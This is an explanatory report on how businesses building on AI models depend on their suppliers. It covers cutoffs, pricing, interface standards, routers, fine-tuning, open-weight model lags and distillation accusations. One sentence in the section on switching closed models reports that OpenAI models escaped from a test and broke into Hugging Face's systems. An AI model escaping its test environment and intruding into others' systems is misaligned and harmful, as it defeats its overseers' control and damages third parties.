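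### When a supplier starts selling the same product

Windsurf and Cursor became competitors of their suppliers when they changed owners or seemed about to. A builder can also become a competitor if its supplier starts selling a similar product.

龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？* ("Will Anthropic and OpenAI stop selling businesses their most advanced AI technology?") summarizes an August 17, 2026, report by The Information, a technology news site. Canva, which makes design software, buys models from Anthropic, whose own design product now competes with Canva's main features. Some investors have warned builders that Anthropic might keep its most advanced technology for its own products. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, and Cursor have begun training their own models to depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI.

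A model developer can hurt such a builder without cutting off its access. Suppose a builder charges $20 a month for a coding tool and pays the developer $15 of that for API access to a model, which costs the developer $6 to run. The builder has $5 left for all its other expenses. If the developer sells a similar tool for $20, it has $14 left. The developer could drop its price to $15 and still have $9, but the builder would have nothing left if it matched that price.

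Subscription terms can also favor a developer's own products. In 2026 Anthropic limited the use of Claude subscriptions in other companies' tools. A subscription has a fixed monthly price, while API customers pay for what they use, so heavy users may pay much less with a subscription. For them, a limit of this kind makes Anthropic's own tool cheaper than a builder's, even if the API's terms and prices stay the same.

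Safety restrictions can have the same effect. The Information noted that Anthropic and OpenAI do not have to weaken the models in their own products as they do the versions they sell. If a security company can get only the restricted Fable while Anthropic's security product uses a stronger model, the security company has a worse product even if the restriction is justified.

But a developer that drives away a builder loses the revenue from that builder's customers. In the example, the developer earns $9 a month from each customer of the builder's coding tool and $14 from each customer of its own. Since 9 is about 64% of 14, the developer earns more by keeping the builder unless more than about 64% of the builder's customers would otherwise buy the developer's tool. Apple had much less reason to keep its clone makers in 1997, because it lost money on licensing if even one clone in 15 replaced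 a sale of its own.

The real figures are not public, but API sales bring Anthropic and OpenAI billions of dollars. The Information's report also suggests that Anthropic, as the leader in that market, would face a large antitrust investigation if it withheld its models to hurt competitors. Neither company therefore seems likely to stop selling advanced models entirely while API sales are so valuable. A developer could more easily give its own product a new model a month early. It would lose little revenue, and a builder would struggle to prove that the head start was deliberate.

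### How much can builders trust the rules?

These disputes are a poor guide to how often developers cut builders off. They became public because someone complained and reporters were interested. A builder that has used the same model for three years without trouble is not news, so the record makes developers look less reliable than they are. But the cases also involve companies with well-known executives and many users. A five-person company that lost access might get no answer from its supplier and no press coverage, so public cases may end better than private ones.

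The risk of losing access depends heavily on which builders one counts. If two companies out of 10,000 receive a cutoff notice in 15 months, hardly any builder should worry. But two of the four leading coding tools that American Bazaar named in June 2025, Windsurf and Cursor, had lost access or received notice by the end of August 2026. Four companies are too few to give a reliable rate, and they were in the market where Anthropic and OpenAI were competing hardest. Even so, owners who are thinking of selling a coding tool should expect a much higher risk than a company that uses Claude to answer customers' emails.

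In all of these cases, the developer mainly aimed to restrict competitors or companies it thought might help them. Apple and Intel did something similar, and ordinary builders on their platforms mostly stayed. Unlike those two companies, AI developers keep entering new markets. Canva had no reason to consider itself Anthropic's competitor when it only made graphics software, and a company that is safe today may be restricted once its supplier launches a similar product.

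Builders show no sign yet of leaving in large numbers. 龙 cites Bloomberg's report that Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $11.5 billion in the second, so the Windsurf dispute a year earlier probably didn't drive many customers away. These figures are little help in judging how customers reacted to Fable, because Anthropic released the model only three weeks before the second quarter ended. Revenue can also keep rising while builders prepare to leave, as Harvey and Cursor may be doing.

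A builder can limit the damage by negotiating for notice. Suppose it needs ten weeks to adapt its product to another model and loses $10,000 each week it lacks a working one. With five days' notice, which is what Windsurf had, it loses about $93,000. With the 76 days that Cursor had, it avoids that loss because it can finish the work before the cutoff. In the builder's rule, notice reduces *K*, the cost of a cutoff, even if the chance of one stays the same. Cursor's contract also left time for OpenAI and SpaceX to reach a new agreement, which they could hardly have done in five days.

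## How hard is it to switch models or move a fine-tuned one?

A builder can usually send its requests to another company's model after changing a few lines of code. Getting equally good results takes longer, because the builder has to retest its product and rewrite its *prompts*, the instructions it sends to the model. Fine-tuned models are the hardest to move. A builder that fine-tuned one of OpenAI's private models cannot take the result anywhere else.

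### One request format for many models

A program that uses a model through an API sends a message to a web address. The message contains the model's name, the text the model should respond to and a secret key that identifies the customer, all under fixed labels. OpenAI's format for these messages, Chat Completions, became the common one. Competitors accept it too, so a builder can try another model by changing the address, the key and the model's name.

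Google began accepting OpenAI's format for its Gemini models in 2024, and Anthropic did the same for Claude in 2025. Anthropic presented this mainly as a way to test and compare models, because some features, such as lower prices for text that a builder sends repeatedly, worked only in Anthropic's own format. In February 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced that its customers could also use OpenAI's format to fine-tune open-weight models, including Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

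Like ISA, Chat Completions is one company's design that its competitors use freely. But an ISA card did the same job in a Compaq as in an IBM PC/AT, whereas two models can answer the same message differently. The shared format only ensures that the new model will accept the request.

OpenAI introduced a newer format, the Responses API, in March 2025 and kept the old one, Chat Completions. By November 2026 it had announced shutdown dates for several other features but not for Chat Completions, so builders can switch when it suits them.

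### Routers

A *router* is a service that passes each request to one of several models. OpenRouter is the best known. Developers connect their code to OpenRouter once and can then choose among more than 400 models from over 80 suppliers (SiliconANGLE, *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal*, 2026). OpenRouter reads the model's name in each request, forwards the request to a company that runs that model, and returns the answer. Developers pay OpenRouter from a single prepaid balance.

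Some models are available from several companies. Anthropic, Google and Amazon all run Claude Opus 5, so a router such as OpenRouter can send a request to Google if Anthropic's computers fail. This helps during an outage but not when the model itself is restricted. When Anthropic turned off Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, a router could only have offered a different model.

A builder that uses a router also depends on the router. In August 2026, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy one, OpenRouter, for a price that news reports put between $7 billion and a little over $8 billion. The research firm Forrester called OpenRouter a "strategic control point," since customers find, choose and pay for models there. But OpenRouter would be fairly easy to replace because it uses OpenAI's format too, so a builder could point its code at another router or directly at the model developers.

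### Can a company own an interface?

Clone makers used clean rooms to prove they had not copied IBM's BIOS code. A rival that accepts OpenAI's format doesn't need a clean room to show it hasn't copied OpenAI's code, because that code stays on OpenAI's computers. The rival does copy the format's labels and their arrangement, and American courts have considered similar copying in several cases.

One case involved Lotus 1-2-3, the spreadsheet that had helped sell the IBM PC. Borland copied the Lotus menus into its competing spreadsheet so that customers could keep using the small programs they had written for 1-2-3. In 1995 an appeals court ruled that the menus were a "method of operation," which copyright does not protect. The Supreme Court split 4–4 the next year, which left the ruling in place but did not make it binding across the country.

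The Supreme Court later took up a similar dispute in *Google v. Oracle*. For its Android phone system, Google had copied about 11,500 lines from Java, a programming language that Oracle later acquired. The lines named and organized the tasks that Java could perform for programmers. Google wrote its own code to carry out the tasks, much as Compaq had written its own BIOS, but it kept the same names so that programmers could use what they already knew. In 2021 the Court ruled 6–2 that the copying was fair use, without deciding whether copyright covered the lines at all.

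OpenAI's format is far smaller than what Google copied, and competitors copy it for the same reason, so OpenAI would probably lose a copyright suit over it in the United States. This is not certain, because fair use depends on the facts of each case. Fair use also does not protect a company from patent or contract claims. *Google v. Oracle* concerned only the interface, so it gives a builder no right to the model that answers the requests.

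### The Model Context Protocol

In many products, the model has to use other software, such as a calendar or a customer database. Anthropic published the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) in November 2024 as a shared way to make those connections. A small program attached to the calendar lists what the calendar can do, such as "find a free hour," and the builder's product passes that list to the model. If the model outputs a request for a free hour, the product sends it to the calendar and returns the answer to the model.

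Without a shared protocol, 10 AI products that each work with 20 tools could need 200 connections. With one, each product and each tool needs to support the protocol only once, for 30 implementations in total. A builder that changes models can also keep its connections, much as an office that bought a Compaq could keep its modem cards.

OpenAI and Google adopted MCP in the spring of 2025. That December, Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that manages shared software. Anthropic therefore can't start charging for MCP or change it alone. Compaq had similarly given its rivals the EISA design and accepted that all nine companies had to agree on changes. But Compaq was defending against IBM, while Anthropic gave up control of MCP before anyone had organized against it.

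Anthropic gave up little revenue by doing this, because it sells access to Claude, not MCP. A protocol that connects Claude to more tools makes Claude more useful, although it does the same for GPT and Gemini. IBM likewise gained from a large supply of ISA cards until customers could put them in other companies' computers.

### OpenAI's rule for routers

Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has required companies to get its approval before giving others direct access to its models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) applies this rule to any "model-access intermediary platform" but says that an application does not need approval merely because a model powers its features. For example, a travel company doesn't need approval to use GPT for planning trips in its app, but a service that sells the travel company access to GPT does. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) says that permissions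 in existing agreements still apply.

OpenAI gave as examples routers and AI gateways, which are similar services that companies use to manage their model traffic. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that approved services must have safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards and must investigate suspected misuse. They must also coordinate enforcement, which Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) ("OpenAI offers Justin Sun an amnesty") takes to mean that if one service bans a user, the others must refuse that user too.

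Without such a rule, a router can hide its users from OpenAI. If 1,000 people use GPT through one router, OpenAI may see a single large customer, and someone copying the model could spread the work over several routers. The rule also protects OpenAI's revenue. Huxiu reports that some resellers use pools of cheap accounts to offer access at 5% to 30% of the official price.

Customers of these resellers may not be getting the model they paid for. An audit cited by Huxiu found that resold models scored as much as 47% lower than the same models bought from their developers. In almost 46% of identification tests, the result did not match the advertised model. Approval could therefore benefit honest customers as well as OpenAI.

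The requirements will be hardest on services that promise anonymity. b.ai, a router run by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, has more than 2 million users and lets them log in and pay without giving their names. Huxiu expects b.ai either to change substantially or to drop GPT, because it would struggle to investigate users it can't identify. Larger services such as OpenRouter may benefit if their smaller competitors can't meet the requirements.

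OpenAI used to control access more tightly. It once reviewed individual applications before release, and it made builders register them until November 2022. The new rule applies to the services that make it easiest for builders to leave OpenAI, not to the builders themselves. Its wording still lets a company write routing software for its own app without asking OpenAI. But if OpenAI refused to approve a router, the router's customers would have to open accounts with OpenAI or do without GPT.

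### What takes longer to move

A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. The new model may give longer answers, refuse different requests or put a date where the builder's software needs a price. The builder has to run a set of typical requests through both models, compare the answers and revise the prompts. OpenAI recommends this comparison even when customers move from one of its own models to the next.

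*Agents*, models that carry out a task in many steps, are harder to switch because small differences in accuracy add up. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a ten-step task without an error about 90% of the time, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time does so about 74% of the time. A builder might not notice the difference when testing single answers, but its customers would notice that about one task in four went wrong.

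Some developers also supply the software around the model. OpenAI's Agent Builder let customers assemble an agent from ready-made parts, and its Assistants API stored conversations and files for them. These features saved work at first, but customers had to replace them if they left OpenAI. Those who stayed could also have to replace them, because OpenAI scheduled the Assistants API for removal in August 2026 and Agent Builder for November 30, according to its *Deprecations*.

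Also on November 30, OpenAI was due to shut down its testing service and a feature that stored customers' prompts. It told customers to move their prompts into their own code and recommended that those using the testing service switch to Promptfoo, a testing tool that also works with other companies' models. Customers had to do this work, but afterward they held their own prompts and tests, so they could leave OpenAI more easily.

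Retiring a model also reduces the extra cost of switching to a competitor, because customers have to retest their products even if they stay. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and scheduled its shutdown for December 11, 2026, recommending GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. Suppose a builder would spend $8,000 to retest its product for GPT-6.1 Sol and $10,000 to retest it for Claude. Moving to Claude costs $10,000 more than doing nothing while GPT-5 is available, but only $2,000 more than staying with OpenAI once GPT-5 is gone. IBM created the same problem for itself in 1987, when customers who wanted a faster IBM computer had to replace their cards.

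Contracts can discourage a customer from switching models even after the technical work is done. Many large companies promise to spend a certain amount with a cloud provider in exchange for a discount, and can lose whatever they haven't used by the deadline. The agency Digital Applied (2026) explains that Oracle's customers can spend such credits on OpenAI's models at their negotiated discount. A customer with $300,000 of unused credits will think of GPT as already paid for, so a cheaper model from outside the arrangement may not save it anything that year. The commitment makes it expensive to leave Oracle, but not necessarily OpenAI, because Oracle's cloud also sells other developers' models.

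### How often do companies switch?

Few surveys have measured how often companies switch models. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 people responsible for technology at companies that build with AI. Over the previous year, 11% had switched to another supplier, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had made no change. About one in seven of those that changed models also changed suppliers.

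That could mean that switching suppliers was difficult, or that most companies were satisfied with their supplier's next model. The survey is also more than a year old, and its question misses shifts between models at companies that use several at once. Such a company can send most requests to Gemini one month and to Claude the next without dropping a supplier. Routers have grown large by serving this kind of use. OpenRouter handles more than 300 trillion *tokens* (words or parts of words) a month, but that total doesn't measure how many customers move work from one model to another.

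### What fine-tuning changes in a model

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. At each stage, the model multiplies a list of numbers representing the text by one of these matrices to get a new list. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in every matrix, which takes a lot of computing power and produces a file as large as the original model.

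In 2021 Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced a cheaper method, *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. It leaves the original matrix, *W*, alone and learns a correction to add to it:

W′ = W + BA

*A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. *A* reduces an incoming list of 4,096 numbers to 16, and *B* expands those 16 back into 4,096, which the model adds to the result it would have produced without them. *A* and *B* each have 65,536 numbers, so training has to set 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million it would otherwise have to set. The 16 is the correction's *rank*. A higher rank allows a more complicated correction but means more numbers to train.

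*B* starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. Training then adjusts *A* and *B* until the model does better on the builder's examples. This works because teaching an existing model a new style or task usually takes a fairly simple change. With GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the method reduced the file Hu's team had to save for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

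The small file, which engineers call an adapter, is useless without the model it corrects. It is like a list of corrections to a book that gives only page and line numbers. With a different edition, the list would change the wrong words. If another model's matrices are a different size, the adapter can't be added to them. If the sizes match, the adapter would probably still make the new model worse, because models trained separately arrange what they have learned differently.

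A company that fine-tunes one of OpenAI's private models therefore could not take the result to a competitor even if OpenAI handed over the adapter, because it would also need the original weights, which OpenAI does not release. A company that starts from an open-weight model can keep copies of both the model and the adapter and run them on any suitable computer. It should first check that it can download the adapter, because a cloud service may host an open-weight model but keep customers' adapters on its own system. When a better model comes out, the company still has to train a new adapter for it.

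The training examples are easier to move. A builder with 5,000 answers written by its own support staff can use them to fine-tune any model whose developer allows fine-tuning. But OpenAI's policy forbids customers to use its models to write, label, rank or select training material for a model meant as a substitute for OpenAI's. A fine-tuned Qwen that replaces a fine-tuned GPT looks like such a substitute, so a builder that had GPT write its examples may need OpenAI's permission to reuse them, unless its contract already grants that permission.

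### What can builders still fine-tune?

OpenAI is ending the service that let customers fine-tune its models themselves. It closed the service to new customers on May 7, 2026, and in July it excluded existing customers that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can train new versions until January 6, 2027. They can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models.

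For most of them that will not be long. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their smaller "mini" versions and all models fine-tuned from these are due to shut down on January 14, eight days after training ends. OpenAI had already scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for shutdown in October. OpenAI says it may sell some customers dedicated computing capacity so that they can keep using a retired model.

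Customers learned of the January 14 date on October 14, three months ahead. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models and three for specialized versions, such as those for programming or research. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 look like general models, so OpenAI seems to have given half the notice it promised. Like the Unity customers who objected to new terms for finished games, OpenAI's customers had invested under one set of expectations. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on the company's developer forum, one customer asked whether the money spent on fine-tuning had been wasted.

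A year earlier, OpenAI had compared an ordinary GPT model to a shop-bought suit and called fine-tuning "the tailored option." Tessl, which makes tools for AI programming, attributes the change to better general models, which can often follow detailed instructions without extra training. If that is right, many customers can replace their fine-tuned model with a good prompt, which they can also try on Claude or Gemini. OpenAI's decision hurts customers that have already paid for fine-tuning, but new customers will be less tied to OpenAI than they would have been.

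A prompt is not always a good replacement for a fine-tuned model. AWS promotes fine-tuning as a way to get good results from smaller, faster models. A company that answers millions of simple requests a day could pay more and keep its customers waiting longer if it sent a long prompt to a large model instead.

Anthropic has offered even less. Shankaran, the founder of the software company CallSphere, wrote in 2026 that the only Claude model customers could fine-tune was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and that they could do it only through Amazon's Bedrock service, not Anthropic's own API. According to AWS, Bedrock customers can also fine-tune several of Amazon's own Nova models. In 2025, Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 2.5 models on its cloud, but they could run the tuned models only there.

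### How Cursor built Composer 2 on an open-weight model

Cursor, the coding tool that OpenAI later threatened to stop supplying, took the other route. On March 19, 2026, it launched its own programming model, Composer 2. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, the launch announcement did not mention where the model came from. After users asked, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

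Cursor did much more than train a small adapter. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes two stages of training. The first continued Kimi's *pretraining*, the long initial training in which a model learns to predict text, on mostly code. The second used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, says the team made the practice tasks as similar as possible to real work in Cursor. The team also found that the better the model had learned to predict code in the first stage, the more it gained from the second.

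Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work done through typed commands, and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. Cursor's previous model, Composer 1.5, scored 47.9 and 65.9 respectively. These scores do not show how much of Composer 2's ability came from Cursor's training and how much from Moonshot's, because they do not include Kimi K2.5, the Moonshot model Cursor started from. Cursor made Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5 using the same steps, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

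Moonshot cannot shut down Composer, because Cursor does not need Moonshot's computers to run it. But Cursor did rely on Fireworks AI. *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* says the company provided the computing service that ran the model during reinforcement learning, so that Cursor did not have to build its own. Fireworks is easier to replace than a model developer, since other companies can also run open-weight models. Replacing Kimi would be harder, because Cursor would have to repeat both stages of training on the new model. A model trained with Cursor's tools might also do less well in a different product.

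Few builders could afford to do what Cursor did. A small company could more realistically train an adapter for Qwen or for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. AWS says its version of reinforcement learning for these models needs only a small set of prompts, rather than the large collection of examples that fine-tuning has traditionally required.

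## Can rival and open-weight models replace restricted ones?

A builder that loses access to one company's best model can usually find a competitor's that is about as good. A builder that wants a model no developer can withdraw needs an open-weight one. In 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly three to seven months behind the best closed ones, which is close enough for many products, and they also cost less.

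### Switching to another closed model

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 166, a little behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). About a week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it.

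So a builder that loses one of these models in a commercial dispute, as Windsurf did, has good alternatives. Rival closed models help less when a developer has restricted its model for safety, because they often refuse the same requests. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. When Hugging Face tried to use AI to analyze the records of the attack, the leading closed models refused for security reasons, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Hugging Face ran open-weight models on its own computers instead.

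### How many months behind are open-weight models?

From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day by finding how long ago the best closed model had scored no higher than that day's best open-weight model.

The scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times, each time with a different random sample of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, which is a generous test. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) but below GPT-5.2 of December (153.7). Each score is uncertain by several points, so Kimi could still count as having caught up with GPT-5.2. When Epoch AI required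 the open-weight model to outscore the closed one, the average lag rose to six months.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions, possibly because their developers work harder to improve results on public tests. Closed developers also don't always release their most capable models, so the index omits some of them.

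*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A company that could not use Chinese models, perhaps because its customers forbade them, therefore faced about twice the lag. Raschka gives no error range, and a difference of a few points on the index could change these lags by weeks.

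CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, got broadly similar results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models only on hacking. On 70 short tasks in its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. But it warned that its results did not predict how quickly open-weight models would match the large improvements in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that April.

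The next model in the series, GLM-5.3, was still six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Anthropic's own researchers considered it closer on one important skill, building complete attacks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that it could build them much as Mythos Preview could, about five months after Anthropic had restricted that model to approved defenders.

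| Ability | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| General | June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
| General | December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Hacking | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Spatial reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

The spatial reasoning result in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* comes from a test that used photographs of furniture assembly. The lag in one skill can be nearly twice the lag in another, so a builder should look for a test that resembles its own product.

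It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, founder of the AI company Doubleword, extended a trend line on one Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag would reach zero on December 3. He did not take this very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months for the whole period (Dborin 2026, *Prediction*). Raschka published his figure of 93 days on December 3.

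In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of benchmarks for models from different years. People design a benchmark around tasks that are difficult for models of the time, so it is a poor measure of much older or newer ones.

### When does a lag of a few months matter?

If the best models are improving quickly, a model only a few months behind can still be much less capable. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an Artificial Analysis index in June, a level GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5, which Anthropic had released a week before GLM-5.2, scored 60.

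A model's lag, measured in days, also grows by one day each day, no matter how much the best model improves. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Five days later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on Raschka's index against Kimi's 337. That day, Kimi's lag grew by only one day, even though builders with access to Fable 5.2 now had a much better model.

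Epoch AI also measured the gap in points, and it averaged 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI more than eight months. The same open-weight models were four months behind on Epoch AI's main test, six on its stricter one, and more than eight at the rate OpenAI had been improving.

Task length gives a more practical idea of the gap. The evaluator METR measures how long a task, in the time it would take a skilled person, a model can complete half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind. If closed models can handle tasks twice as long every *D* months, the longest task they can do is longer than an open-weight model's by a factor of

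2^(4.4/D)

Mozilla estimated *D* at 5.5 months, which makes the factor 1.74. When a closed model can do a 12-hour task, an open-weight model can do one that takes about 7 hours. If the task length closed models can handle doubled every three months, the factor would be almost 2.8, and the open-weight model could only do a task of about 4 hours.

Whether a rival or open-weight model can replace a restricted one depends on the product as much as on the models. The difference between the models probably doesn't matter for a product that sorts customers' emails, since either can do the job. A company selling a tool that writes whole programs has more to lose from using the weaker model, because its customers can switch to a competitor that uses the better one.

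### Price and use

Open-weight models are usually cheaper than closed ones, but the difference varies widely. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model on September 1, 2026, scored three points below the leading closed model on an Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much. It scored two points below Fable 5 and cost 30% as much. These are list prices per token, and some models use more tokens than others for the same work.

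AISI compared the cost of whole tasks, using only those that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, 40% of the $15.17 that Opus 4.6 cost, although it cost about 54% as much as Opus for the same number of tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

Savings of this size can keep a builder in business. In an earlier example, the builder of a coding tool charged $20 a month and paid $15 of it for a closed model. If it switched to a model that cost 40% as much, it would pay $6 and keep $14 instead of $5, enough to match a price cut by an AI developer with its own coding tool. It would need to be sure that customers didn't mind the weaker model.

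Estimates of how much builders use these models depend heavily on whom researchers study. The Menlo Ventures survey of mid-2025 found that companies used open-source models for 13% of their AI work, down from 19% six months earlier. A study by the model-routing service OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025.

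Menlo's small sample left out most individual developers. OpenRouter's customers chose a service for trying many models, so they were more likely than others to use unusual ones. Its figures also miss companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Both studies predate Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which Cloutier and colleagues consider the first open-weight models that can do much of the programming and agent work behind Anthropic's growth.

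A newer comparison makes open-weight use look larger. Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for other companies, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's API processed at the end of March. But the figures are from different months, and OpenAI's excludes ChatGPT.

A model's share of tokens or tasks is also a poor guide to its share of spending. At the costs AISI found, a company that split its tasks equally between Opus 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 would spend 29% of its model budget on GLM-5.2. With an equal split between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, DeepSeek's share would be only about 2%. Open-weight models could therefore take over much of the work while closed developers continued to collect most of the revenue.

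That revenue has been growing very quickly. Anthropic's revenue was about $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $46 billion. By August, Cloutier and colleagues put the annual rate above $65 billion. The second-quarter figure is weak evidence about competition from the strongest open-weight models, because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 only two weeks before the quarter ended and Kimi K3 came later. The August figure is better evidence, although customers had had only a few weeks to switch by then.

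Investors did not seem to expect cheap substitutes to ruin the business. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record, and ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That valuation is only a forecast, based on hopes for products that do not exist yet. In July, however, Axios had raised the possibility that plentiful open-weight models would make AI more like a commodity and reduce closed developers' profit margins. Margins could shrink without ruining the business if use grows faster than prices fall.

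### Did Chinese developers catch up by copying?

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies named six companies and listed the American models each had targeted. The six include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, which made most of the open-weight models in the comparisons above. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

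China rejected the accusation. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's progress to its own technological strength, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). The commerce ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, used distillation, and accused the United States of a double standard. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

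The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, and OpenAI has accused Elon Musk's xAI, an American company, of breaking its terms. But distillation can still violate a contract, and the American complaint is mainly that the companies got access they were not entitled to and used the outputs in ways the terms prohibited.

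People who accept that distillation happened disagree about how much it helped. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security. In November Reuters reported that one American official considered it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

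Figures on computing power are consistent with copying. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5 and, much less certainly, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. If both estimates are right, Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5's score, less than six months later, with about 9% of the computing. Distillation would help explain this, but a company that follows others can also save computing by reading published research and avoiding approaches that have already failed.

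The timing suggests copying is not the whole explanation. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Training a large model takes months, so Moonshot probably did much of the work before it could collect any of Fable 5.1's answers. It could still have used answers from earlier models, or added some from Fable 5.1 near the end of training.

CyberScoop describes the campaigns as using billions of tokens, while Moonshot said it pretrained the original Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. Even 50 billion copied tokens would be only about 0.3% of that. That is too little to teach a model language or general knowledge from scratch, but it could be valuable later in training, when a few good examples of how to solve a hard problem can make a large difference.

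A better test would be whether Chinese models fall further behind when copying becomes harder. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as developers got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Fable 5 had a classifier for distillation from its release in June. Yet Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and the later Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind. This fits the view that Chinese developers can now do most of the work themselves, but the evidence is weak because nobody outside the companies knows how much copying the new defenses stopped.

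### How copying a model differs from copying a BIOS

Compaq's copy of IBM's BIOS stayed useful for years because software companies kept writing for the same design. But when a developer matches a closed AI model, the model's owner will soon replace it. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after Fable 5.1.

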